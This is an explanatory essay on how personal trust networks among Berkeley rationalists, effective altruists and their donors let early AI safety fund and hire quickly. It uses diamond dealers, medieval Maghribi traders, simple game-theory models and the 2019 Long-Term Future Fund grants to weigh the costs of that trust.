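# How personal trust networks let early AI safety coordinate quickly, and what that cost

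## The people, places and money of early AI safety

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing severe harm. Its technical researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, a problem called alignment, and how to test them for dangerous abilities. Others in the field work on law, policy and public advocacy. AI safety is concerned with much larger harms, up to human extinction, than the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which deals mostly with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

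For most of its history, the AI safety field was a few hundred people. Many of them lived in or near Berkeley, California, and knew one another as friends, housemates or partners. They founded organizations, gave out money and hired largely on one another's word. Members of the field still dispute whether this made it quick and capable or closed and easy to deceive, though it may have done both.

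### Outside the universities

The oldest organization in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. He first wanted to speed up the creation of an AI more capable than people at every mental task. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field and its donors, that MIRI turned to the dangers of such an AI in 2005, after its staff realized it might do people great harm. In the same decade, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the first large academic centre to study these dangers. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on years of mailing-list discussions with people at MIRI and brought their ideas to a much wider public.

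Few academics followed him. Until quite recently most of them dismissed the subject as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The sceptics had some grounds for doubt. Only a minority of the people at MIRI and the Oxford institute had a background in technical AI research, as Campos and Schiff note. The machines those people worried about also did not exist yet, so nobody could run experiments on them. Some academics did take up the subject, most notably at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. But US federal funding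 agencies showed little interest in alignment research, and most organizations went to private donors instead.

Academic research on AI safety was still scarce at the end of that period. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort the 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety was the main subject of about 35 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, and of nearly 1,300 in 2025, or 6.4%. These counts include work on misuse and security, so much of the rise probably comes from researchers who had no ties to Berkeley.

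### Berkeley

The rationalist community, a social movement devoted to clear reasoning, formed around LessWrong, a blog that Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Many of today's prominent safety researchers say his writing there, including the core essays known as the Sequences, brought them into the field. Many of them still publish first on LessWrong. The site has a more selective companion, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that the forum's moderators want newcomers to have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. The team that revived LessWrong in 2017 took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and also runs a conference campus in Berkeley.

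In 2012 rationalists founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that taught the community's methods at workshops lasting a few days. The workshops also made people want to move to Berkeley. In *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, a rationalist organizer from Vancouver recalls friends coming home in 2013 amazed by what they had seen and persuading others to attend a workshop too. The whole group then became gloomy because Canadians could not easily get permission to live in the United States. In other cities, members did move. Melbourne, by this account the second rationalist hub after the Bay Area, lost a generation of members at once. Seattle lost at least half a dozen in under two years, including some organizers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described similar losses in New York.

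These are the memories of organizers who had reason to resent the losses, though organizers in different cities give similar accounts. One reader objected that the thriving community the visitors remembered had existed only at the workshops. That may well be right, but many of the people most committed to the cause still ended up within a few miles of each other.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, brought a worldwide membership and several billion dollars, which the rationalists had lacked. It took its name in Oxford in 2011 and at first focused largely on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation. Some of its members came to think that preventing human extinction would do more good. Before EA arrived, according to *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, the rationalists' plan for alignment had amounted to little more than "read the Sequences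 and then donate to MIRI...?" In Seattle and Vancouver, the local rationalist organizers largely moved over to EA.

### The donors

A small group of donors funded MIRI at first. The lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became their first investor. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, became another of the field's main private backers and now gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, pools donations from many EA donors and distributes them mainly as small grants, often to individuals.

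Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is much larger than all of these. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became a separate organization in 2017, and mostly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, it granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025.

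This left young researchers with very few places to apply, run by people who mostly knew each other. Governments have since added another option. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) in 2023, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, lists AISI as a grantmaker alongside Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

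### How many people

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them in technical research. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Of the 70 technical organizations and research groups on his list, 13 began before 2020 and 23 began in 2021 or 2022.

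McAleese searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that this counts only the staff of organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and misses people who do the same work elsewhere, especially in universities. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had put 10. A reader at a Cambridge institute complained that McAleese had overcounted there, listing 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The totals are reliable for little more than the order of magnitude and the direction.

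MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, paid for a fuller survey in the spring of 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who did the counting, describes some of the difficulties. One man was listed in a senior position at four organizations because he had funded many of them and had taken on roles along with the grants. The count missed contractors, including the one doing it. Even the AI companies employ few people for this work. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

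### Work, home and friendship

Early AI safety was so small and concentrated in so few places that people's work and private lives overlapped. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies, and that some researchers in EA and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online only to others in those circles. Successful local groups usually had shared houses, as Melbourne did before its exodus. One disillusioned Berkeley member wrote that the rationalist project served largely as a way for people to find mates. Such ties also existed at the top of the field. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a well-known safety non-profit, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Nobody seems to have measured how common these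 relationships were. Academics also marry one another, so often that the trouble couples have finding posts at the same university is called the two-body problem. But a university couple does not usually depend on a handful of donors who move in the same social circle.

### The case for trust

People who know each other this well can skip many steps. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" when he already knows the person and can send a message. When the applicant is a stranger, he has to find out for himself whether they are capable and honest.

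The fullest defence of this way of working is *Keep EA high trust*, a post about EA as a whole on its online forum. It dates from the months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent EA donor, when many members were calling for more transparency and tighter governance. The author, who admits to knowing many of the people concerned, defines a high-trust community as one whose members expect each other to behave well and so spend little time checking. The post argues that distrust makes cooperation harder. For instance, several EA organizations shared one back office, and critics who feared conflicts of interest wanted to break up the arrangement, at considerable expense. The post argues that distrust also makes it harder to delegate, because someone who needs approval before spending money often cannot act at all. It adds that the resulting forms,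 reports and paper trails slow everything else down and give people the message that their colleagues expect them to steal.

AI safety had two further reasons to work like this. The first was that many of its members believed they had little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI, about the delay at the fastest conferences, are like three years elsewhere. The second was that the early field had few academic posts and hardly any published papers, so a formal procedure would have had little to check. The people best able to judge a newcomer were those who had argued with them for years. The strongest version of the thesis is that a small group of friends with a common purpose can found organisations, fund them and hire in days where others take months, and lose nothing by it, because they already know what they would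 learn from the checks.

That thesis combines several claims that could each be true or false separately. One is that friends get from an idea to a working project sooner than people who must apply and wait. Someone could settle this by comparing the dates of their projects with those of a more formal funder doing similar work, if funders and founders kept records of them.

Overhead is the time and money spent on applications, checks, contracts and approvals, and it is separate from speed. A fast decision can still take up much of an expert's week, while a slow one may have spent most of its time in a queue, where nobody was working on it. Savings in overhead also have to be weighed against the time and money needed to repair mistakes that a check would have caught.

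The bolder claim is that people who know a candidate select better than strangers with a form and an interview. They have seen more of the candidate, but they can choose only among people they have met, and able outsiders who never got a reply don't appear in anyone's results. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside the universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

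The last claim is that the arrangement keeps working when the field grows, when strangers apply, and when somebody whom everyone trusts turns out to be dishonest. *Keep EA high trust* concedes that a trusting community will sometimes be cheated, and accepts this if it does not happen too often. Someone answered that high trust is "cheap in the good times and expensive in the bad". A former hedge fund manager likened it to selling options, which brings in a small, steady income until it brings a loss that many firms do not survive. The author replied that the answer depends on how trustworthy the members really are, and that if they are honest and competent, checking them is a pure waste. But people who have stopped checking are badly placed to know whether the members are honest and competent, and even the author, who disliked scrutiny, wanted some of it from time to time.

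## Why trust between friends can replace contracts and checks

In the wholesale diamond trade, a merchant negotiating a sale will hand another merchant a bag of stones to examine in private. The bag may be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the seller has no insurance against the other merchant swapping a good stone for a worse one or a fake. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, uses this custom as his first example of social capital, the sociologist's term for anything in people's relationships that lets them do what they otherwise could not. Without it, he writes, the dealers would need expensive bonds and insurance, or could not trade at all. The people who ran early AI safety relied on one another's word in a similar way, and the reasons this works among diamond merchants also indicate where it is likely to fail.

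### What friends already know

Before any deal, somebody has to find out whether the other party is able and honest. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, a legal scholar's study of New York diamond dealers, points out that a handshake deal can cost as much to set up as a written contract, because each side must learn the other's reputation before they negotiate. Friends can skip this step because they已 already know each other for other reasons. Coleman gives the example of a social scientist who keeps up with neighbouring fields by chatting to colleagues, but he adds that this works only at a university where most of the colleagues keep up themselves.

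Two researchers who have argued about alignment for years know each other's thinking well. They may know much less about whether the other keeps proper accounts or treats junior staff decently, since an argument over dinner gives few chances to observe either. Secondhand knowledge is even weaker. One reader of the forum post that defended high trust in EA wrote that much of their confidence in the movement's leaders came from stories told by more involved members, and wondered what would follow if a friend had misremembered.

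Reputations are hard to pass on, even for people who make a living from them. Diamond brokers earn about 1% of the sale price, partly for knowing whom to trust, but dealers' standards differ. Bernstein notes that a dealer of sixty may abhor what a dealer of thirty considers ethical, and an Israeli dealer told her that small groups inside his exchange traded mostly among themselves, each with its own idea of fair dealing. Saying "she's completely trustworthy" is therefore more useful when the speaker and listener already agree on what counts as bad conduct.

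### What a cheat stands to lose

A good record alone does not explain why someone should stay honest when the sums get larger. Coleman explains this by network closure, the degree to which a person's contacts know each other. In his example, A deals with B and C. If B and C have never met, A can cheat B and lose only B's business. If they know each other, B tells C, and the two can punish A together, or C can reward B for punishing A. Coleman writes that reputation cannot arise where contacts do not know each other.

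Closure is stronger when people have several ties to each other. The New York diamond merchants whom Coleman describes lived in the same part of Brooklyn, married into each other's families and attended the same synagogues, so a thief would have lost family and community ties as well as his trade. A Berkeley researcher who shares a house with a colleague and has friends at the main funders is in much the same position. These ties strongly discourage cheating, but they also discourage people from reporting it, because the person who speaks up may have to go on living with the cheat's friends.

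The diamond dealers used formal rules to enforce trust rather than leaving it to gossip. The New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it, posted every candidate's photograph for ten days so that members could object. Newcomers then spent two years on probation. A member who introduced an out-of-town dealer took full financial responsibility for that visitor's debts on the premises, whereas someone who vouches for a friend to a grantmaker usually risks only embarrassment. Members brought about 150 disputes a year to the club's private arbitration system and settled about 85% of them in a compulsory round of conciliation. If a member did not obey a judgment within ten working days, the club hung his picture in its rooms and informed the other exchanges in the world federation, which had twenty in all.

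Bernstein concludes that fear for their reputations, more than arbitration, keeps dealers honest. Dealers told her that they offered the same terms to non-members, who have no right to arbitration, and she found that non-members seldom took each other to court either. The dealers' account of their own honesty is weak evidence, but the scarcity of lawsuits is stronger.

A group can also punish people who have cheated nobody. In the early 1980s the club expelled a dealer named Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. Bernstein says the real reason was that he published a list of diamond prices, which gave outsiders information that insiders had kept to themselves. The club also asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped. Rapaport sued, settled and rejoined. He later sat on the club's board of arbitrators, and his list became an established part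 of the trade. Coleman argues that strong norms can suppress conduct that would benefit everyone, as well as harmful conduct. A close circle can punish whatever its members dislike, which may include criticism of the circle.

The diamond merchants' arrangement lasted for generations, but under particular conditions. Since these accounts appeared, Richman (2017) has reported in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among the merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in their arbitration system. Bernstein had already noticed some early signs: the trade was spreading to Asia, younger dealers who knew their partners less well were writing down terms, and lawyers had begun to appear at arbitration hearings.

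### When honesty pays

Game theory makes those conditions more exact. Suppose two people deal with each other repeatedly. If both are honest in a round, each earns R. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns a larger amount, T, in that round, but the partner then stops cooperating for good, and the cheat earns only P in every later round. People value a payoff in the next round less than the same payoff now, partly because they are impatient and partly because there may be no next round. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a next-round payoff as a fraction of its value now, between 0 and 1.

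Staying honest for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, numbers chosen only for illustration, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A person who gives the next round more than half the weight of this one does better by staying honest, even if they have no conscience.

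Bernstein applies a closely related model, by the economist Robert Sugden, to the diamond dealers. In Sugden's model, honesty is stable if the chance of another round exceeds what a player gives up by being honest divided by what the player gains from the partner's honesty. (Her article prints the fraction upside down, which would require a probability above one.) She thinks the dealers meet this condition easily, because they expect to meet again and because a dealer whose buyer fails to pay may in turn default on someone else. She also notes that honesty is only one of the stable outcomes, since nobody gains by being the first to trust in a group where everybody expects to be cheated.

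Closure lowers the threshold. Suppose a person has n partners, cheats one of them, and loses all n from the next round onwards. The gain is still T − R, but the loss in each later round is now n times R − P, so that the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + n(R − P)].

With the same payoffs and ten partners, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. If only two of the ten hear what happened, it falls only to 0.33. This lower threshold is the whole advantage of a circle of friends over a list of contacts, and it depends on bad news spreading.

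It also depends on any cheating being small in scale. Somebody who cheats all ten partners in the same round, before any of them can warn the others, gains ten times as much, and the threshold returns to 0.5. A larger prize also raises the threshold, which reaches 0.96 with one partner and a temptation of 50 instead of 5. Bernstein reports that diamond dealers usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly so that nobody has the chance to run off with one. Dealers are also wary of expelling members from their club, because an expelled member has nothing left to lose.

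Many people in AI safety believed that little time was left, which lowers δ in this model. Someone who sees a 10% chance each year that ordinary careers will end can still have a yearly discount factor of up to 0.9. That is far higher than small, repeated dealings require, but too low to protect a prize of 50.

### Merchants who could not watch their agents

Most of the New York dealers could see each other every day. Whether reputation can discipline people hundreds of miles apart is a harder question. Economic historians have argued about it for years, using the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant who shipped goods to an agent in a distant port could not watch him, so the agent could steal the goods or lie about the price he got for them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the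 difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot watch them. A funder who pays a researcher to think for a year has the same problem.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, attributed the Maghribi traders' success to what he called a coalition. In his account, the traders shared news of one another's conduct, so an agent who cheated one of them could expect to lose the business of all. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders went to court to enforce agreements with their agents. Edwards and Ogilvie do accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, and that this helped.

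The argument often depends on single words in individual letters. Traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money, and Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped dealing with him, although nobody had charged him in court. Edwards and Ogilvie say that the accusation was made before a court of law and that the traders who rebuked him were 315 miles away, much closer than Sicily. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) answers that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. In his letters, Abūn complains that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been" and that nobody in those lands will go into business with him.

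Greif's reading of this case seems stronger. Whatever the room was, Abūn's letters deal with his reputation and hardly at all with the law. But Greif also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name and still had little success in rebuilding his network. A group that punishes quickly on rumour will sometimes ruin an innocent person, and it may have no procedure for correcting the mistake.

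It is much less certain how often the traders relied on courts. Greif has always accepted that they used them for some purposes, so the disagreement is over how often. Only 26 of the 818 published documents of known traders come from courts, but people did not deposit their papers systematically, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the surviving ones can't be used to judge how much courts mattered. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, went back to more than 200 of the merchants' letters and took a position between the two sides. She describes close clusters of traders joined by a few people with ties to more than one cluster, and argues that such a network might have supported trade with little or no help from the courts. If she is right, a circle of friends in Berkeley and another in Oxford need only a few well-connected people between them for reputations to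 travel. Those few people then matter a great deal, because information they choose not to repeat may never reach the other circle.

Adding formal rules to such a network can do harm as well as good. In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer (2014) used a theoretical model to compare communities with courts. They found that each supports cooperation in different kinds of dealings, but that courts weaken enforcement by the community. This gives some support to people in EA who feared that new procedures would damage existing trust. However, the finding comes from a model, and the Maghribis' history supports a mixture of reputation and law better than it supports either alone.

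### People who want the same thing

Unlike diamond dealers, who compete with one another, people in AI safety mostly think of themselves as working towards one goal. An agent who wants what the funder wants needs less watching. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, an essay written during a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives the example of Kyle Scott, who became research assistant to Nick Bostrom. Scott already wanted to advance research on human extinction, and he reasoned that each hour he saved Bostrom was another hour for that research. A contract could hardly have specified all the small ways such an assistant can be useful.

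Coleman says that a norm of forgoing self-interest for the good of the group helps new social movements grow through a "small group of dedicated, inward-looking, and mutually rewarding members". This is a fair description of early AI safety. In the repeated game, a shared aim makes cheating less attractive. If a would-be cheat cares enough about the damage to the cause to value the temptation at 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold for a single partner drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If he values it at 3 or less, he has no reason to cheat and nobody needs to punish him.

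This has limits. One problem raised in the same essay is free-riders, who accept help from the group and give none back. A shared goal also doesn't make people competent, and an honest person who agrees with you entirely may still lose your money. Worst of all, a strong belief in the cause can become a reason to deceive. The essay gives the example of Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, the founders of GiveWell, who once promoted it on blogs and email forums while hiding their connection with it. They presumably thought that more money for good charities was worth a small deception. After other people found them out, GiveWell published a full account and an apology, and wrote to its donors.

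The essay argues that even people who judge acts only by their results should nearly always keep to ordinary honesty, because one member's lie damages the reputation of all the others. The advice is sound, but it appeals to the group's long-term interests, and the person most tempted to break the rule is likely to be the one most certain that this case is an exception.

### When a check costs more than it saves

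Suppose that a funder is deciding whether to check applicants before paying them. A check costs c and catches a share d of the cheats. Each cheat who gets through causes a loss of L. If a share q of the applicants are cheats, a check prevents a loss of q × d × L on average, so skipping it is cheaper when

q < c/(dL).

These numbers are again only illustrative. Suppose a check costs $2,000, perhaps a couple of days of someone's time, and catches 80% of cheats. If a cheat costs $50,000, the threshold is 2,000/40,000, or 5%, so the funder should check only if more than one applicant in 20 is dishonest. If a cheat costs $10 million, the threshold is 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

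Under this rule, friendship justifies skipping a check in fewer cases than its defenders usually claim. If 3% of strangers would cheat but only 0.5% of friends would, a funder using the same check should examine strangers once a cheat could cost more than about $83,000, and friends once it could cost more than $500,000. The funder should check nobody below the lower figure and everybody above the higher one, so knowing someone personally changes the decision only between the two.

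A funder can easily set L too low. The loss from a dishonest grantee includes damage to the reputation of everyone who vouched for them and any harm to people outside the deal, and it may be many times the grant. The rule also leaves out the people whom a check deters from applying, so it understates the value of checking. But a check can also insult honest people or delay their work. That harm belongs in c along with the time spent checking, though few organizations would know how to estimate it.

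The hardest number to find is q. A statistical rule of thumb is that if N checks find no cheats, one can be about 95% confident that the true share of cheats is below 3/N. Sixty clean checks would therefore justify the 5% threshold, if the checks never missed a cheat. The 0.025% threshold would need 12,000, about eleven times the number of people McAleese estimated were working in AI safety in 2025. The field could not have compiled enough clean checks to justify leaving its members unchecked when $10 million is at stake, so funders who skip the check at that level are relying on their judgement of character.

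### The argument inside effective altruism

The forum post that defended high trust in EA is in effect an argument about q and c. It claims that very few people in EA organizations would cheat. It lists accusations that members made after FTX collapsed: one organization had not published its conflicts of interest, another had stopped issuing reports on its grants, and a third had bought an abbey. According to the post, each case had a good explanation or was at worst a bad decision made in good faith, a personal lapse or an honest disagreement, and checking can't prevent those. The post also concludes that when people search hard for bad conduct and find little, everyone should trust more.

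That reasoning is correct if the search was a good one. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that someone is a cheat. A clean result from a check that catches 80% of cheats should lower your estimate to about 1%, but if the check catches only 10%, your estimate should fall only to about 4.5%. Readers who disagreed with the post mostly argued that the search had been of the weaker kind. One pointed out that EA's leaders had declined to answer many questions about FTX, apparently on legal advice, and that the known facts were compatible with anything from no error at all to wilful blindness.

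The post is more persuasive about how distrust harms cooperation, delegation and morale. Honest people bear these harms every week, and critics who proposed new safeguards seldom tried to measure them. One reader who agreed that personal trust would not scale asked for estimates of what different safeguards would cost organizations, but no one in the discussion gave any figures.

The most telling reply compared high trust to selling options, because of the pattern of these costs over time. Suppose a funder makes 100 decisions without checks, one applicant in 200 is a cheat, and each cheat would cost the funder $1 million. Skipping the checks, at $2,000 each, saves $200,000. The checks would have prevented $400,000 of losses on average, so skipping them was a mistake. But there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 applicants cheats. In that case the funder has saved the money and lost nothing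 to cheats, and will probably conclude that the policy was right.

The author was willing to accept the risk of an occasional disaster, but another reader was not. This reader argued that people who had lost confidence after FTX would leave if everyone else carried on as before, and that EA would have to work under closer scrutiny for a while to win trust back. Others doubted that a community could return to high trust once it had given it up. Someone answered that EA had already done something similar, since the early GiveWell had distrusted even the standard measures of health benefits and had devised its own.

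The post's recommendations were less extreme than its title. Its motto was "trust but verify". It favoured occasional checks, and asked people to judge someone by what a check finds, not by the fact that they are being checked. It also asked people seeking answers to make clear that they had no particular reason for suspicion, and people proposing a new rule to state its drawbacks. Most of the critics could have accepted all of this. Under the checking rule, however, occasional checks should start with the people who have the most money and authority, and those are generally the people everyone knows best and would feel most awkward about checking.

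### Too closely tied

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work on personal relations in economic life Coleman drew on, warned in 1985 that trust also creates opportunities to cheat. A stranger cannot embezzle from you because you would never give a stranger access to your account. The more you trust someone, the more that person can take. Granovetter credited personal relations with keeping such betrayals rare, but he also observed that large frauds usually need several people who trust one another. The ties that let a group of friends set up a charity in a week would help a group of swindlers just as much.

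The sociologist Brian Uzzi studied clothing firms in New York in the 1990s. He found that contractors with close, long-standing ties to manufacturers were less likely to go out of business than those who dealt with everyone at arm's length. Close partners told each other things that a contract would never have covered, and solved problems together as they came up. But the advantage reversed for firms that did nearly all their business with close partners. They heard little from outside, and losing one important partner could bring them down. The firms most likely to survive had some close partners and also dealt with people they hardly knew.

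## Giving grants on personal recommendation

In April 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 and published their reasons. One manager had founded a company with a man he recommended, and another lived in the same house as one of his grantees. Both disclosed these ties, and the argument that followed left an unusually full record of how grants were made on personal recommendation. Three years later the much richer FTX Future Fund gave independent people budgets to hand out and also ran an open competition for grants, so the two methods can be roughly compared.

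### How five volunteers chose

The Long-Term Future Fund had recently changed management. Sempere (2021) recalls in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* that under Nick Beckstead, the fund had given mostly to established organizations, with little explanation. The new team made more grants, took bigger risks and wrote long explanations, most of them by Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong. The team's five members were unpaid and had other jobs.

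The Long-Term Future Fund took applications for about a month, then reopened for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and received almost 100 applications in total. According to its EA Forum post (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), the members and two advisers, one of them Beckstead, scored each application from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, mostly without conferring, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. They discussed every application that at least one of them liked, contacted references and some of the applicants, and revised their scores. Nearly every grant that remained had at least two fairly strong supporters.

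Some members disliked the result because the top of the list was full of projects that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was excited about. Partway through the month of review, they changed the method. Each member now proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, largely at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed a grant, and how to spend another 45%. They added up the proposals for the 45% until the money ran out. The new method added one grant and removed another, which suggests that the voting rule mattered less than who was voting.

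The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, made the final decision on each grant. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report, CEA approved 21 grants worth $875,150, and private donors paid for the other two. CEA had rejected one of those two twice, first because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals and then, after it was revised, because it fell outside the fund's usual scope. A donor who knew about the application paid the $20,000 anyway.

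### Reasons that rested on acquaintance

Anand Srinivasan received $30,000 to work out what particular AI systems can and cannot represent internally. Alex Zhu, who recommended him, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that the two had founded a software company together, where Srinivasan managed six engineers for two years. Zhu said he recommended the grant because the research looked promising and because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he and Srinivasan talked. He gave the same reasons, in almost the same words, for two other researchers who received $30,000 each. He added that researchers at MIRI would assess all three men's work.

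Two years of working with someone is better evidence of ability than an application form. But readers could not check what Zhu learned in conversation, and people tend to start companies with those they already find interesting to talk to. MIRI's assessment was a real check, although it would come from people in the same circle, after the money had gone out.

Matt Wage recommended $40,000 for Shahar Avin, mainly to hire a research assistant. Wage thought well of Avin's earlier work and wrote that "multiple people we trust" had recommended him. For a $50,000 grant to the psychologist Lucius Caviola, he cited the good impression of one EA academic, also unnamed. A donor reading this could not tell how well the referees knew the applicants, or whether Avin's referees had formed their opinions separately. If they shared an office and talked every day, their recommendations might reflect a single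 shared opinion.

Habryka hesitated more over Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research. Habryka, the grant's main supporter, lived in the same group house as Flexman and had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could verify. He went ahead because he and others thought Flexman might become a strong researcher, and because John Salvatier, whose work he admired, strongly recommended Flexman and wanted to hire him. When a reader asked for more detail, Habryka added that Flexman had helped run a small hedge fund that made money, had done research at Brown University and had scored well in forecasting tournaments. A stranger would have put this record at the top of an application, but it was missing from the published case, perhaps because the people deciding already had an opinion of him.

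Habryka made the plainest argument for preferring insiders when he recommended a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts, a forecasting group, and wanted to do research on her own. He had read a little of her work and liked it, but said this was not why he recommended her. He argued that it is easier to find a new place for someone who has already shown skill and earned trust than to find someone new. An equally able outsider, he wrote, would need a few years to understand the community and prove trustworthy. If he was right, funding McCaslin saved the field a good deal of time, but every newcomer would have to wait years to earn the same trust.

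Trusted contacts could also outweigh the evaluator's own doubts. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, asked for money to continue his research on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired Turner for reviewing mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, publishing his ideas early and asking for criticism, but doubted that this line of research would help much with alignment. He recommended $30,000 because other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited by the work, and said he would probably not have done so without them. They acted much like journal referees, except that Habryka chose them and left most of them unnamed.

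The largest grant, $150,000, went to CFAR, the Berkeley workshop organization. CFAR provided administrative support to LessWrong, which technically made Habryka a CFAR employee. He worked in the same building and admitted he was slightly reluctant to speak harshly of individuals there. He still criticized CFAR at length, mainly because its founding staff had left and it was struggling to attract talented people. He supported the grant partly because CFAR might have had to lay off staff without it. Because he disclosed his ties, readers could discount his opinion, but they could not know what someone without those ties would have decided.

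### Two teams the evaluator did not know

Habryka had never met Mikhail Yagudin, who wanted $28,000 to give *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 students at two mathematics olympiads. The book is Yudkowsky's long fan novel about scientific reasoning. Nobody had strongly endorsed Yagudin's team, and Habryka called this the weakest part of the case. He therefore argued for the plan itself in one of his longest explanations, which covered how the book affects readers, why olympiad students were a good audience, and whether the team could deliver. He still relied on reputation for the last question, since Yagudin was working with two groups that had already run similar projects successfully.

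This grant drew some of the sharpest criticism. One reader objected that there was no evidence the books were a good use of $28,000, that olympiad winners already reason well, and that cheaper books would introduce them to EA more directly. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund what they think is most effective, even if they cannot share all their evidence. The reader's objection about evidence was fair, but the reader could make it only because Habryka had set out his reasoning step by step. Zhu's reasons for funding Srinivasan contained much less that a critic could examine.

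Habryka also recommended $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre for rationalists in Moscow, and said he would want to talk to its organizers more before making other grants like it. In this case he could point to a public record, since Kocherga had largely supported itself for four years and drew about 100 people a week to its events. A funder can judge strangers quite well by what they have built, but a young researcher with an idea seldom has anything to show.

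### The argument about strangers

In a discussion with the Long-Term Future Fund, a reader asked why applications had failed. The first reason Habryka gave was that some people had good plans, but he could not assess those people without spending a lot of time, which he did not have. He said this probably explained why the grants were skewed towards people the team already knew. A critic in the same discussion wrote that living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, should not be a key part of getting a grant.

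Habryka replied that about six of the 14 grants he had written up went to people he had never dealt with directly. He said he relied more on mutual contacts and on a record of good judgement in public discussions. One applicant had benefited from a reference from the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had once exchanged emails. The fund had also chosen members who knew different people, and only Habryka lived full-time in the Bay Area. He denied getting to know applicants at parties, which he found exhausting. He had worked on problems with many of them, and he argued that a few hours of this reveals more than an interview, where the applicant is trying to look good. This is a persuasive account of how to judge someone, but it doesn't help an applicant who has never had the chance to work with anyone at the fund.

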